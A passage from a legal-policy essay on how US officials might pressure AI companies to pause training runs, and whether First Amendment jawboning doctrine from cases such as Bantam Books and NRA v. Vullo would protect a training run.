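Under the decision rule, such doubts should encourage a company to refuse. They were of little use to Anthropic once it had the letter, because a company that disobeys an order risks prosecution if its lawyers are wrong, whereas one that ignores a threat risks only that officials will carry it out. Anthropic obeyed while publicly objecting. A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued instead, filing its complaint on 23 June, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the case did not settle whether the order was lawful.

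### An order as a bargaining counter

The letter of 12 June was a formal order, but officials used it much like a threat. They sent it after a request had failed, then offered to lift it in return for concessions it did not require. The letter required a licence for foreign users, but the new classifier and the promises about future models came out of the negotiation.

This puts the case on the border between formal and informal pressure. With most formal orders, a company can read what it must do to comply, and a court can compare the demand with the statute. The Commerce Department did not publish its letter or any standard for lifting the controls, so Anthropic had to learn in private talks what the department wanted. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department often sends such private letters to stop particular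 exports of chips to China, but had never sent one so broad. The procedure also has few internal checks. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

An official could try the same method on a training run by imposing a restriction within her power and offering to lift it in exchange for a pause that she has no power to order. The terms that Anthropic and Lutnick described concern safeguards, testing and release, and do not mention a pause in training. An export order might still disrupt training directly. Mayer Brown says that on a broad reading of the letter, a company might need licences for foreign employees who develop or maintain its AI systems. A developer that had to remove those employees from a project at short notice might be unable to continue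 a run.

The order also changed what other companies could expect. One person told Axios the next day that "companies will not screw with the White House", and OpenAI soon agreed to restrict GPT-5.6. In July a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, and he replied that companies now knew it had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". In terms of the rule, the government had raised every developer's estimate of p by punishing one of them. But the punishment also led to a lawsuit, hostile questions in Congress and the temporary loss of a tool that allies were using to defend their computer systems, so the government may hesitate to do it again.

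### Slower threats

Officials have other, slower ways to cause problems for AI companies. As of December 2026, no official had publicly offered not to use them in return for a training pause.

| Threat | Who can carry it out | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission case | The commission, through a lawsuit or a settlement | Probably months or years after its demands of October 2026 |
| Congressional inquiry | Committees of the House and Senate | Under new leadership from 3 January 2027 |
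| Federal statute | Congress, with the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto | 2027 at the earliest |

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection law. Its inquiry into the AI companies became public on 30 September, a day after the White House accord, in reports including *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026). On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, according to *Scoop* (Curi, 2026). It asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, and planned to make senior executives testify.

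The companies have to spend money and attention on answering the subpoenas immediately, but the FTC can't punish them until it shows that they treated consumers unfairly or deceptively, for example by exaggerating how safe a model was. A settlement could cover the models themselves, as in 2021, when the FTC required Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, to delete facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos. The FTC might conceivably seek limits on training as well, if it could connect the training with harm to consumers.

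For now the inquiry gives the companies little reason to pause, because the FTC is asking about things they have already done. A pause would not undo them, so refusing one hardly changes the risk of a penalty. That would change if the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, indicated that a pause would count in a company's favour. He also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, so he regularly has reason to talk to the companies about safety. Curi reports that Ferguson thinks companies shouldn't release unsafe systems, a demand that concerns release rather than training.

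State attorneys general have come closer to challenging development itself. A group of them sued OpenAI on 14 October for allegedly misleading users about the safety of its chatbot. In November California accused the company of knowingly developing models without the necessary safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree*. A week later OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to exceed certain levels of capability until they could better understand and monitor their models. The timing alone is weak evidence that the lawsuit prompted him. But his proposal fits the decision rule, since OpenAI would lose much less by stopping if its rivals stopped too.

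Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections and will control the committees and their subpoenas from January. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists the technology inquiries that lawmakers have said they want. Senator Maggie Hassan, who wants legislation, plans hearings on AI safety after federal investigators got four leading chatbots to produce information that could help someone plan a terrorist attack (Tom's Guide, *US senator readies AI safety hearings*, 2026). A committee can embarrass a company and take up its executives' time, but it cannot fine a company for training a model or order it to stop. It could be more useful for checking a pause that a company had already promised, because an executive who lied to the committee about whether a training run had stopped would risk prosecution.

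The threat of legislation works best on companies that dislike the bill. In December 1993 senators held hearings on violent video games and threatened to impose a rating system by law. The industry set up its own ratings board the following year. The publishers acted together, so none gave up sales to a rival by going first.

Anthropic and OpenAI are harder to threaten with regulation because they want stricter rules. Their leaders repeated their calls for tighter guardrails on 30 November (Grande, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*). They would lose much less by holding back if a law also bound their rivals, so they have little reason to pause in order to prevent one. A lawmaker could threaten them with much harsher rules than they are asking for, but Trump has promised never to stifle AI and would probably veto them. A developer that opposes regulation might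 take the threat more seriously, though it could well finish its current training run before Congress voted.

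## When pressure becomes unconstitutional coercion

A senator who threatens AI companies with a harsh new law is acting lawfully, because proposing laws is part of her job. But the First Amendment forbids officials from threatening a company in order to punish or suppress speech, even if they never carry out the threat. The Supreme Court established this rule in 1963, in a case about paperback books.

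### The Rhode Island blacklist

In 1956 Rhode Island's legislature set up a Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth. Its members reviewed books and magazines, voted on whether they were fit for people under 18, and wrote to the distributors of those they found objectionable. By January 1960 they had listed more than a hundred publications, including the novel *Peyton Place* and issues of *Playboy*.

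The commission could not ban a book or prosecute anyone. It wrote to distributors asking for their "cooperation", or thanking them for it in advance. But the letters usually also mentioned that the commission had a duty to recommend prosecutions to the state's attorney general, and that the local police had the same list of titles. A police officer would generally call soon afterwards to ask what the distributor had done. Max Silverstein & Sons, the wholesaler for most of the state, received at least 35 of these notices. Silverstein stopped filling orders for the listed titles, sent staff to collect unsold copies from shops, and returned them to the publishers.

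Four New York publishers sued. Rhode Island's highest court found no censorship because a distributor could ignore the letters and had no reason to fear prosecution if his books were not obscene. The US Supreme Court disagreed in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). Justice William Brennan accepted that Silverstein would have broken no law by refusing to cooperate, but wrote, in a passage Lakier quotes, that people "do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats" to prosecute them. The commission had set out to stop the sale of these books and had succeeded.

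Brennan objected mainly that the commission had bypassed the courts. Rhode Island had to prove at a criminal trial that a book was obscene before it could punish someone for selling it. The commission acted without proving obscenity, and the state's attorney general conceded that several of the listed publications weren't legally obscene. Brennan therefore treated the notices as a prior restraint, which stops publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts rarely allow prior restraints. Brennan added that police could still talk to a distributor before prosecuting him, if they genuinely wanted to help him obey the law.

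Justice John Marshall Harlan, dissenting, thought the commission needed only to moderate its tone, and that a distributor who disagreed with it could ask a court for a ruling or wait for a prosecution and defend himself. Lakier explains that few distributors would have done either, because a wholesaler carries many titles and loses little by dropping one, while an obscenity charge could ruin his reputation even if he won. In the earlier decision rule, C was so small that even a slight risk of prosecution would make him comply. An AI company would lose far more by giving up a training run, so it is more likely to resist, but a threat against it is no more lawful.

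### The insurance regulator and the gun lobby

The Supreme Court case *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024) arose from a campaign by Maria Vullo, a New York official, against the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group. Vullo ran the state's Department of Financial Services, which oversees banks and insurers. She could investigate them, bring civil charges, refer cases for criminal prosecution, and enter into consent decrees, which are binding settlements that can include large fines.

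Vullo regulated the companies behind the insurance the NRA offered its members, but not the NRA itself. Lockton administered the policies, Chubb and Lloyd's of London underwrote them, and the NRA took a share of the premiums. One policy, Carry Guard, broke New York law because it covered people who intentionally committed crimes with a gun and because the NRA promoted it without an insurance licence. Vullo began investigating it in October 2017, after a tip that originated with a gun-control group. Lockton and Chubb suspended the policy within weeks, and she then looked at other NRA policies with similar faults.

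On 14 February 2018 a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida. The justices had to assume that the NRA's complaint was true in its account of what Vullo did next, because she had asked the courts to dismiss the case before either side presented evidence.

On 27 February Vullo met senior executives of Lloyd's. She told them that she and the governor, Andrew Cuomo, wanted to use their powers to weaken the NRA. She also brought up technical violations in the wider market for this kind of insurance, which groups such as the New York State Bar Association offered their members. She said she would be "less interested" in pursuing violations unrelated to the NRA if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. Lloyd's agreed to do less business with them, and in return she would take action only against the Lloyd's syndicates that served the NRA.

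On 19 April she sent insurers and banks guidance letters on managing the risks of dealing with the NRA "and Similar Gun Promotion Organizations". She encouraged them to review their relationships with these groups and take "prompt actions" to manage the risks, including reputational ones. In a press release the same day, she urged them to join the companies that had already dropped the NRA.

The consent decrees followed in early May. Lockton paid a fine of $7 million and Chubb $1.3 million. Both agreed to stop providing NRA-endorsed insurance programmes, even lawful ones, though they could still insure the NRA itself. Lloyd's publicly cut ties with the NRA on 9 May and paid $5 million under its own decree in December.

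The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, ruled for Vullo. It thought that her letters were even-handed attempts to persuade and that she had been doing her job when she met Lloyd's. On 30 May 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that the NRA had to allege conduct that "could be reasonably understood to convey a threat of adverse government action", and that the threat was made in order to punish or suppress its speech. The NRA had done so, but the justices didn't decide whether its allegations were true (FindLaw, 2024). In July 2025 the Second Circuit ended the case by granting Vullo qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages if the law was unclear when they acted.

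A plaintiff therefore has to show that a reasonable person could have understood the official's conduct as a threat and that the official wanted to punish or suppress speech. Vullo argued that the insurers had admitted breaking the law. Sotomayor replied that Vullo could pursue those violations but could not threaten enforcement in order to silence the NRA. Vullo also argued that she had targeted business relationships, which are not speech. Sotomayor pointed out that the Rhode Island commission had also targeted a business relationship, the one between publishers and their distributor.

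Vullo had offered Lloyd's leniency instead of threatening it with a penalty, but that made no difference. Sotomayor agreed with the federal government's lawyers that "comply and I'll look the other way" can be just as unconstitutional as "comply or I'll prosecute". So if a training run is protected speech, offering to drop an unrelated export investigation in exchange for a pause is legally no safer for an official than threatening to start one.

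### Four factors and two concurrences

The Second Circuit considers four factors to tell persuasion from coercion: the official's words and tone, whether she has regulatory authority, whether the recipient felt threatened, and whether she mentioned adverse consequences. Several other appeals courts use the same or similar factors. The Supreme Court accepted these as a useful but incomplete guide, and reached the opposite result from the Second Circuit on the same facts.

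| Factor | Second Circuit | Supreme Court |
|---|---|---|
| Words and tone | The letters were even-handed and meant to persuade | The letters came on official letterhead and singled out gun groups |
| Regulatory authority | Vullo was carrying out her regulatory duties | Her direct power over insurers made her harder to refuse |
| Recipient's reaction | Some may have felt threatened, but the letters were not coercive | Lloyd's struck a deal, and its board came to see guns as a "regulatory" and legal matter |
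| Adverse consequences | The letters mentioned no investigation or penalty | At the meeting, Vullo linked enforcement to dropping gun groups |

The courts differed mainly because the Second Circuit judged the letters and the meeting separately. A letter about reputational risk is mild on its own, but an insurer might read it differently if its regulator had recently said that she wanted to weaken the NRA and would ignore other violations in return for help. An AI company would likewise read an official's email in light of a phone call from the week before, and a court should do the same.

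Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the opinion but warned lower courts not to treat the factors as a formula. Howe reports in *Supreme Court rules for NRA in First Amendment dispute* that Gorsuch called them merely guideposts. He thought breaking the evidence into separate parts had contributed to the Second Circuit's mistake.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson's concurrence matters more for AI companies. She pointed out that governments coerce people whenever they enforce the law, so a court that finds coercion must also ask how it violated someone's freedom of speech. Rhode Island kept books from readers when it frightened a distributor into returning them. But an insurance policy isn't speech, and dropping one doesn't stop the NRA from publishing its magazine or holding its annual meeting. Jackson therefore thought that censorship was an "awkward fit" for the case and that retaliation, meaning government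 punishment for speech already made, was a better one.

A retaliation claim depends on the official's motive. Under a 1977 Supreme Court decision, *Mt. Healthy v. Doyle*, the plaintiff must first show that the speech was a substantial reason for the punishment. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing anyway. For example, a developer investigated just after its chief executive criticised the White House could still lose if the agency proved that it had a good reason to investigate and would have done so regardless.

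An investigation can itself be unlawful retaliation if it is burdensome enough to discourage an ordinary person from speaking. Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group, reported that the social network X was showing companies' advertisements next to extremist posts. Ken Paxton, the attorney general of Texas, then announced an investigation of the group and demanded documents. In *Media Matters v. Paxton*, decided in May 2025, the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, upheld an order that stopped him from enforcing the demand while the group's lawsuit continued. The court thought he was probably retaliating for the article, even though he had not fined the group or charged it with anything.

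### Does a threat have to be overwhelming?

Before *Vullo*, lower courts disagreed about how much pressure from an official amounted to coercion. Lakier divides their decisions into two groups. In one, judges asked mainly whether the official had meant to coerce someone into suppressing speech. In the other, they also asked whether the official had applied enough pressure.

In *R.C. Maxwell v. New Hope* (1984), a borough official asked a bank to remove billboards from its land. The bank complied, partly because it wanted to stay in the council's "good graces". The court found no coercion because the most the council could threaten was proceedings under a zoning rule it had not yet written. In 1997 a federal judge applied similar reasoning to a suit by Mumia Abu-Jamal, a death-row prisoner. National Public Radio had cancelled his commentaries hours before the first was due to air, and Abu-Jamal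 said members of Congress had threatened the network's funding. The judge dismissed the case because Congress supplied only a small part of that funding, so the network could have resisted the pressure.

*O'Handley v. Weber* (2023) is a recent example from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. A state elections office had reported a post by Rogan O'Handley, a conservative commentator, to Twitter. The judges ruled against him because they saw the report as a request that Twitter was free to ignore. But in discussing when a company's decision counts as the state's own, they said that government incentives could sometimes "overwhelm the private party" and essentially compel it to act.

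If courts apply a test of that kind to AI companies, large developers will find it harder to prove coercion. A developer with tens of billions of dollars in revenue can survive pressure that would close a small publisher, so officials could push it much harder before a judge called the pressure overwhelming.

Lakier argues that *Vullo* ended this approach. On her reading, officials may never deliberately use informal power to get around the First Amendment, even if the threat is weak or fails. She applies the same ban to promised benefits, so an official who could not lawfully order a company to stop publishing something also could not offer it a tax break to stop.

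The best argument against Lakier's reading is that the justices did not need to choose between the two approaches. Vullo had direct power over the insurers, was already investigating them, and made a private bargain with one of them, so even a judge who required strong pressure could have ruled for the NRA. Sotomayor said the decision broke no new ground. She listed *Maxwell* among the decisions that examine all the circumstances and did not criticise it. Lakier concedes that the justices did not expressly reject the lower-court decisions that contradict her reading.

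But Sotomayor also relied on cases in which officials had little power to carry out their threats. In one, the Staten Island borough president wrote to a billboard company he did not regulate. In another, *Backpage v. Dart* (2015), Illinois sheriff Thomas Dart pressed two credit card companies to stop serving a classified-advertising website. He hinted that they might face prosecution under a federal law he had no power to enforce. Executives denied that he had coerced them, but the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, ruled against him and said even an empty threat can violate the First Amendment.

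The wording of Sotomayor's test also supports Lakier's view of threats. The test depends on what a reasonable person could have understood the official to mean, and a company can understand a threat and still be able to resist it. If judges protected only those who couldn't resist, officials would be freest to threaten the companies best able to stand up to them.

Her argument about benefits is weaker. Sotomayor wrote that a threat or an inducement "can be coercive", which suggests that some inducements are not. The inducement in *Vullo* was a promise not to punish Lloyd's for violations the regulator had already raised, so Lloyd's risked a penalty if it refused. A company that turns down a new tax break is no worse off than before, and it is hard to call that "adverse government action". Courts might forbid such an offer on other grounds, but that would go beyond what the justices decided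 in *Vullo*.

### Three messages to an AI company

Assume for this exercise that a training run counts as speech, an assumption that the next section tests. An official sends an AI company this invented message:

> "Our scientists think your next model could help people attack hospital computer systems. I've attached their analysis. Please hold the training run until your team has read it."

In the first version, a White House science adviser with no power over the company sends the message. In the second, she sends the same words while deciding whether to renew the company's export licence. In the third, an official who can open investigations sends the message and adds a sentence: "If you are still training on Monday, I will open an investigation into your company."

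| Factor | Science adviser | Licensing official | Threat to investigate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words and tone | Polite, with reasons | Identical | A demand with a deadline |
| Regulatory authority | None | Controls the licence | Can open an investigation |
| Likely reaction | The company weighs the analysis | Its lawyers worry about the licence | It expects an investigation if it refuses |
| Adverse consequences | None mentioned | None mentioned | An investigation |
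| Likely ruling | Persuasion | Depends on context | Coercion, if she means to suppress speech |

The adviser may send her message and add that the company would be reckless to continue. Under *Vullo*, officials may criticize forcefully as well as ask politely. The company may still worry about what her colleagues will do if it refuses, but that worry is not enough to prove coercion without some sign of a threat.

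The licensing official's message is the difficult one, because her job may frighten the company even if she means no threat. In *Missouri v. Biden* (2023), the Fifth Circuit appeals court thought that the FBI's position alone could make its polite requests to social media companies coercive. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Murthy v. Missouri* because the plaintiffs had no right to sue, so it didn't settle the point. In *Vullo*, the justices called an official's power relevant but "certainly not dispositive".

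A judge would look for a link between the official's request to pause training and the company's licence. It would help the company if the official had raised both in one phone call, or if she had delayed the licence after the company refused and approved a rival's on the same facts. An internal email saying "we'll lose the licence if we don't stop" would help a little less, because it is evidence of the company's fear rather than the official's intent. She could protect herself by asking a colleague with no say over the licence to make the request.

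The official in the third version has stated the penalty and the deadline, so the company can easily prove a threat. She might answer that she had good reason to suspect a violation. That would allow her to investigate, and even to warn the company that continuing could break a particular law. But she has offered to overlook the suspected violation if training stops, which suggests that she cares more about stopping the run than about enforcing the law. Vullo's offer to Lloyd's had the same flaw.

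The official could still defend herself by arguing that she wanted to prevent attacks on hospitals and had no interest in what the model would output. The company would then have to show that she was in fact trying to suppress speech.

### The FCC and Jimmy Kimmel

These judgements can be hard even when the official speaks in public, as a case from September 2025 shows. Jimmy Kimmel, a late-night television host on ABC, had accused Trump's supporters of trying to score political points from the murder of Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist. On 17 September Brendan Carr, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), criticised Kimmel on a podcast. He said of the broadcasters, "We can do this the easy way or the hard way", and suggested that the FCC would have more work to do if they took no action.

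The FCC licenses television stations, including those that carry ABC's programmes. Within hours Nexstar, which owns many of these stations, said it would stop showing Kimmel's programme. Nexstar also needed the FCC's approval to buy a rival, Tegna, for $6.2 billion. ABC suspended the programme that evening and brought it back six days later.

Under the four factors, Carr's remarks look coercive. He used the language of an ultimatum, led the agency that licenses the stations, hinted at consequences and got a response the same day. *Vullo* shows that regulators can abuse their power even when enforcing a real legal duty, so it would not be enough for Carr to reply that he was only reminding stations of their duty to serve the "public interest".

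The companies' reasons for acting are harder to establish. Carr denied threatening anyone's licence, and Nexstar said it had made its own decision. Broadcasters also had commercial reasons to drop a host who had angered part of their audience. A court could test these explanations against internal emails and the timing of the decisions.

In a similar case in the 1970s, an earlier FCC chairman, Richard Wiley, pressed the networks to keep sex and violence out of early-evening programmes. He warned of hearings or new rules linking stations' licences to what they broadcast. Network executives testified that they had made the decision themselves, but a federal judge did not believe them, because Wiley's own writings from the time contradicted them, and ruled the pressure unconstitutional. According to Lakier, the Ninth Circuit then set the ruling aside and sent the question to the FCC, which decided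 that Wiley had done nothing unconstitutional because the networks could have resisted him.

Carr could make the same argument about ABC, which put Kimmel back on the air within a week. The network's quick reversal would help Carr if the law forbids only overwhelming pressure. On Lakier's reading, it would not matter, and Carr's remarks could have been unconstitutional even if ABC had never taken Kimmel off the air.

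## Whether the coercion rule protects a training run

Everyone agrees that Jimmy Kimmel's monologue was speech. A training run looks more like a factory at work. A company that wants to use *Vullo* against an official who threatens it over a training run needs an argument like this:

1. Officials may not use threats to achieve something that the First Amendment forbids them to order.
2. The First Amendment forbids them to order a company to stop a training run.
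3. So they may not use threats to make a company stop one.

The first premise is secure, since it restates the rule of *Bantam Books* and *Vullo*. In both cases officials pressured one business to hurt another speaker, and a company forced to give up its own speech should have at least as good a claim. But the premise concerns only the First Amendment. An official who threatens to use powers that Congress never gave her may be breaking some other law, but she breaks this rule only if she is trying to punish or suppress speech.

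The dispute is over the second premise, which claims both that training counts as speech and that the government's reason for stopping it isn't good enough. How good the reason must be depends on how a court sees the order. The orders in the table are invented.

| How the court sees the order | What the government must show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It targets a message | A compelling need, and no less restrictive way to meet it (strict scrutiny) | "Stop training models that disparage the president." |
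| It limits expression for reasons unrelated to the message | An important interest, and no more restriction than that interest requires (intermediate scrutiny) | "Stop all training above this size until your security passes inspection." |
| It does not involve speech | A rational link to a legitimate aim (rational basis review) | The same order, if training is only computation |

Governments usually lose under strict scrutiny and nearly always win under rational basis review.

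### The case for calling training speech

An AI company's lawyers would probably begin with two cases about encryption software. In the 1990s the government restricted exports of such software and counted posting a program online as an export. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put several on his course website. Officials told both men they needed a licence.

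In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled that cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to exchange ideas, and that the licence requirement was a prior restraint. The court withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the rehearing never took place. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects source code. But because code performs functions as well as conveying ideas, the court said the government could still restrict it if the restriction passed intermediate scrutiny.

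*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Texas and Florida laws that limited how social media companies could remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, but Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a company makes an expressive product when it selects and arranges other people's posts, much as a newspaper editor does. An AI developer also makes selections when it decides which texts to train on, which answers to reward and which requests the model should refuse.

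Those choices happen before anyone reads the model's output, so the company also has to show that the First Amendment protects the making of speech. *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), by the free-speech group FIRE, collects decisions in which courts held that it does. In *Anderson v. Hermosa Beach* (2010), for example, the Ninth Circuit struck down a California city's ban on tattoo parlours because it found that the act of tattooing has the same protection as the tattoo. The brief also quotes Justice Antonin Scalia's remark that someone who controls "any cog in the machine" can "halt the whole apparatus."

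Özden (2026), a law student, makes the most detailed argument about training itself in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*. He relies on *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding sites for same-sex couples. Anthropic produces training examples from a statement of the values it wants Claude to have, which it calls a constitution. Özden argues that Anthropic's researchers express those values when they judge whether the model refuses too many requests, or stop training before the model becomes preachy. He sees the finished weights as the expressive work, like the designer's website.

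Özden thinks the Pentagon wanted Claude retrained with different values, and this argument fits such a demand better than it fits a demand to pause. A company that pauses doesn't have to say anything it disagrees with. The judgements he describes also come mostly late in training, when developers shape the model's character. In pretraining the model mainly learns to predict text, so the company would have to point to its choice of data to show that it was expressing anything. Colorado had also conceded that the websites were expressive, and a government lawyer is unlikely to concede that about a training run.

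Özden thinks that rules based on computing power would face only rational basis review. That is probably too generous to the government, because courts normally apply at least intermediate scrutiny to limits on expression, even limits that apply regardless of content. But on his view, the fullest argument for protecting training would still leave room for an order to pause the largest runs.

### The case for calling it computation

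Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish their code, and neither needed a licence to run it at home. A training run produces billions of numbers without publishing them, and nobody can read those numbers the way a programmer reads source code. In written answers to Congress in 2024, FIRE called the components of AI "words and numbers—in other words, speech", a standard that would also cover a company's payroll system.

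*Moody* is also less helpful to developers than it appears, because it concerned feeds that users saw, whereas nobody outside the company sees a half-trained model. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, asked in a separate opinion whether a person makes an expressive choice when a company lets an AI tool decide which posts are hateful.

Not all courts agree with *Anderson* about the making of speech, either. FIRE's brief acknowledges *Price v. Garland* (2022), in which the federal appeals court in Washington upheld permits and fees for commercial filming in national parks. The court reasoned that filming itself gets less protection because a film-maker communicates with his audience later, when he shows the film. That court hears many of the lawsuits against federal agencies.

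A government lawyer would probably describe a training pause as a rule about conduct and cite *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). David O'Brien had burned his draft card on the steps of a Boston courthouse to protest against the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction because the government needed people to keep their cards, whatever they thought of the war. Under *O'Brien*, a rule that incidentally limits expression is valid if:

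- the government has the power to make it
- it serves an important interest
- that interest has nothing to do with suppressing expression
- it limits expression no more than the interest requires

An order to pause training until a company can protect its weights from theft would have a good chance of surviving a legal challenge. The company's best argument against it would be that it could fix its security without stopping the run.

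The government might not need to pass that test. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), officials in New York State wanted to close an adult bookshop because prostitutes were meeting customers there. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not bar the closure, even though it would also stop the shop from selling books. An official could likewise argue that she is stopping a dangerous industrial process and that any loss of chatbot answers is a side effect.

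The *Arcara* majority made an exception for laws that single out people engaged in expression. Three years earlier, the Court had struck down a Minnesota tax on the ink and paper that large newspapers used. Ink, like a computer chip, is not itself expressive, but the tax fell almost entirely on the press. A training order aimed only at AI developers might look similar to a court that considered them speakers.

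### Garcia and the rulings of 2026

Most of these arguments assume that a chatbot's answers are speech. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, said she was "not prepared" to hold that a chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". The case was *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which Megan Garcia brought after her 14-year-old son, who had grown attached to one of the company's chatbots, killed himself. Conway refused the company's request to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds.

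Garcia argued that a speaker must intend to convey a message and that a language model intends nothing, according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*. TLPC, a University of Colorado law clinic supporting her, similarly argued that the model generates text by statistical methods. FIRE responds in its brief that the developers and users have intentions even if the model doesn't. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, argues that words strung together are speech by definition and that a court can only question whose speech they are.

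Conway's ruling gives little guidance on training. The company had relied mainly on its users' right to receive the chatbot's words, and she let it assert that right, but a model in training has no users. Her decision was also provisional, and the parties settled in January 2026 without an appeals court ruling.

No American court is publicly known to have decided whether the government may halt a training run. The closest ruling of 2026 concerned A.B. 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish information about their training data. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reported in March that a federal court thought the law was probably constitutional because the information helps customers choose between models. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, treat California as an early test of such laws. But these disputes are about what developers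 must tell the public, so a court could uphold all of California's disclosure rules without deciding whether training is speech.

Under current law, an order to pause training for safety reasons would more likely than not survive a First Amendment challenge. The encryption cases protect something different, and even a judge who thought training was partly expressive would probably apply intermediate scrutiny. The second premise is therefore doubtful when the official's concern is safety, though she may have other concerns.

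### Why the official's purpose matters

The Supreme Court rejected Vullo's defence that she had regulated only business relationships, because the NRA had alleged that she was trying to punish its advocacy. The NRA therefore did not have to claim that selling insurance was speech.

A training run could have the same role as the insurance. An official who dislikes what a company says can hurt it by stopping its most valuable work. The company can then sue without proving that training is speech, but it must prove that the official was targeting its speech. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor drew this distinction in *Arcara*. She agreed that officials could close the bookshop over prostitution, but wrote that they would face a First Amendment claim if prostitution was a pretext and their real objection was to the books.

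### One demand, three motives

The official from the previous section threatened to investigate a company if it was still training on Monday. Suppose the company sues and obtains her emails, which show why she made the threat.

If the emails show that she was afraid the model could break into hospital computers, the company probably loses. She was worried about what the model could do, and would have been just as worried if its makers had never expressed an opinion. The company's case improves a little if she feared that the model would explain how to attack a hospital, because an explanation is information. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court applied a stricter test than *O'Brien* to a ban on giving terrorist groups advice, because the advice consisted of speech, but it still upheld the ban.

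If a court did decide that training was speech, an official's threat could be unlawful even where a formal order would be valid, because an official who stops a training run with a phone call bypasses the courts, as Rhode Island's commission did.

Suppose the emails show that she was angry about the chatbot's political answers and wanted to stop the company training another model like it. A fairly similar case arose in July 2025, when Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, sent demand letters to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta over how chatbots had ranked the last five presidents on antisemitism. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini had put Trump last, according to Bailey's press release, quoted in Reason.

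Bailey suggested that the companies might have deceived consumers by advertising their chatbots as neutral. He wanted to know whether the companies had trained the chatbots to distort historical facts, according to the Missouri Attorney General's *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*. He also demanded all documents about suppressing or down-ranking inputs to produce a curated response. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* points out that this demand could cover almost everything a company has written about training a language model.

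Bailey didn't ask anyone to stop training, but even if he had, his purpose would still have been to change what chatbots say about a politician. Lakier told Platformer that an attorney general's power to enforce consumer law does not let him threaten enforcement for that purpose. States can punish false advertising, and Bailey would have had a better case if a company had secretly instructed its chatbot to rank Trump last while calling the chatbot neutral. But a ranking of presidents is an opinion, and his only evidence of such an instruction was the chatbots' answers.

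*Garcia* would make such a case difficult for the company. If chatbot answers are nobody's speech, the First Amendment does not protect them from official suppression. FIRE's *Why we shouldn’t let the government hit mute on AI speech* warns that officials could then dictate the answers. The company would have to rely on its users' right to receive information, which even Conway recognised, or on Özden's view that developers express their values through training. I expect most judges would accept one of these arguments rather than let an official decide what a chatbot says about the president.

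Bailey never sued, so no court ruled on his letters. Kazaryan and Haek note that he had himself accused the Biden administration of jawboning social media companies in the lawsuit that became *Murthy v. Missouri*. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, told Platformer that the legal rule doesn't help much if companies would rather appease officials than fight them.

Finally, suppose the emails show that the official was furious with the chief executive for criticising the White House. This is the company's easiest case, because his criticism is clearly speech and the court wouldn't have to decide whether training is too. In *O'Hare Truck Service v. City of Northlake* (1996), a city had stopped using a towing company after its owner supported the mayor's opponent. The Supreme Court let the owner sue even though towing cars isn't speech. An AI company would bring the same kind of retaliation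 claim, as Anthropic has done against the Pentagon.

Real emails would probably show mixed motives, since an official may fear a model and also dislike the man who runs the company. A court could look at whether she made the same demand of rivals with equally capable models, and at what she would have accepted instead of a pause. She was probably worried about safety if better safeguards would have satisfied her, but probably not if she wanted an apology or a kinder chatbot.

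### If training is not speech

If the courts decide that training is only computation, not speech, even a blunt threat from an official who is honestly worried about safety would not violate the First Amendment. The company would have to argue instead that the official lacked the power she threatened to use, or had misused it.

If the First Amendment did not protect a training run itself, it would still protect the developer against officials who interfere with a run to suppress or punish the developer's speech. The company could also keep publishing research and source code, and its executives could keep speaking. So if an official demanded that the company pause training and keep quiet about why, the First Amendment would still apply to the demand for silence.

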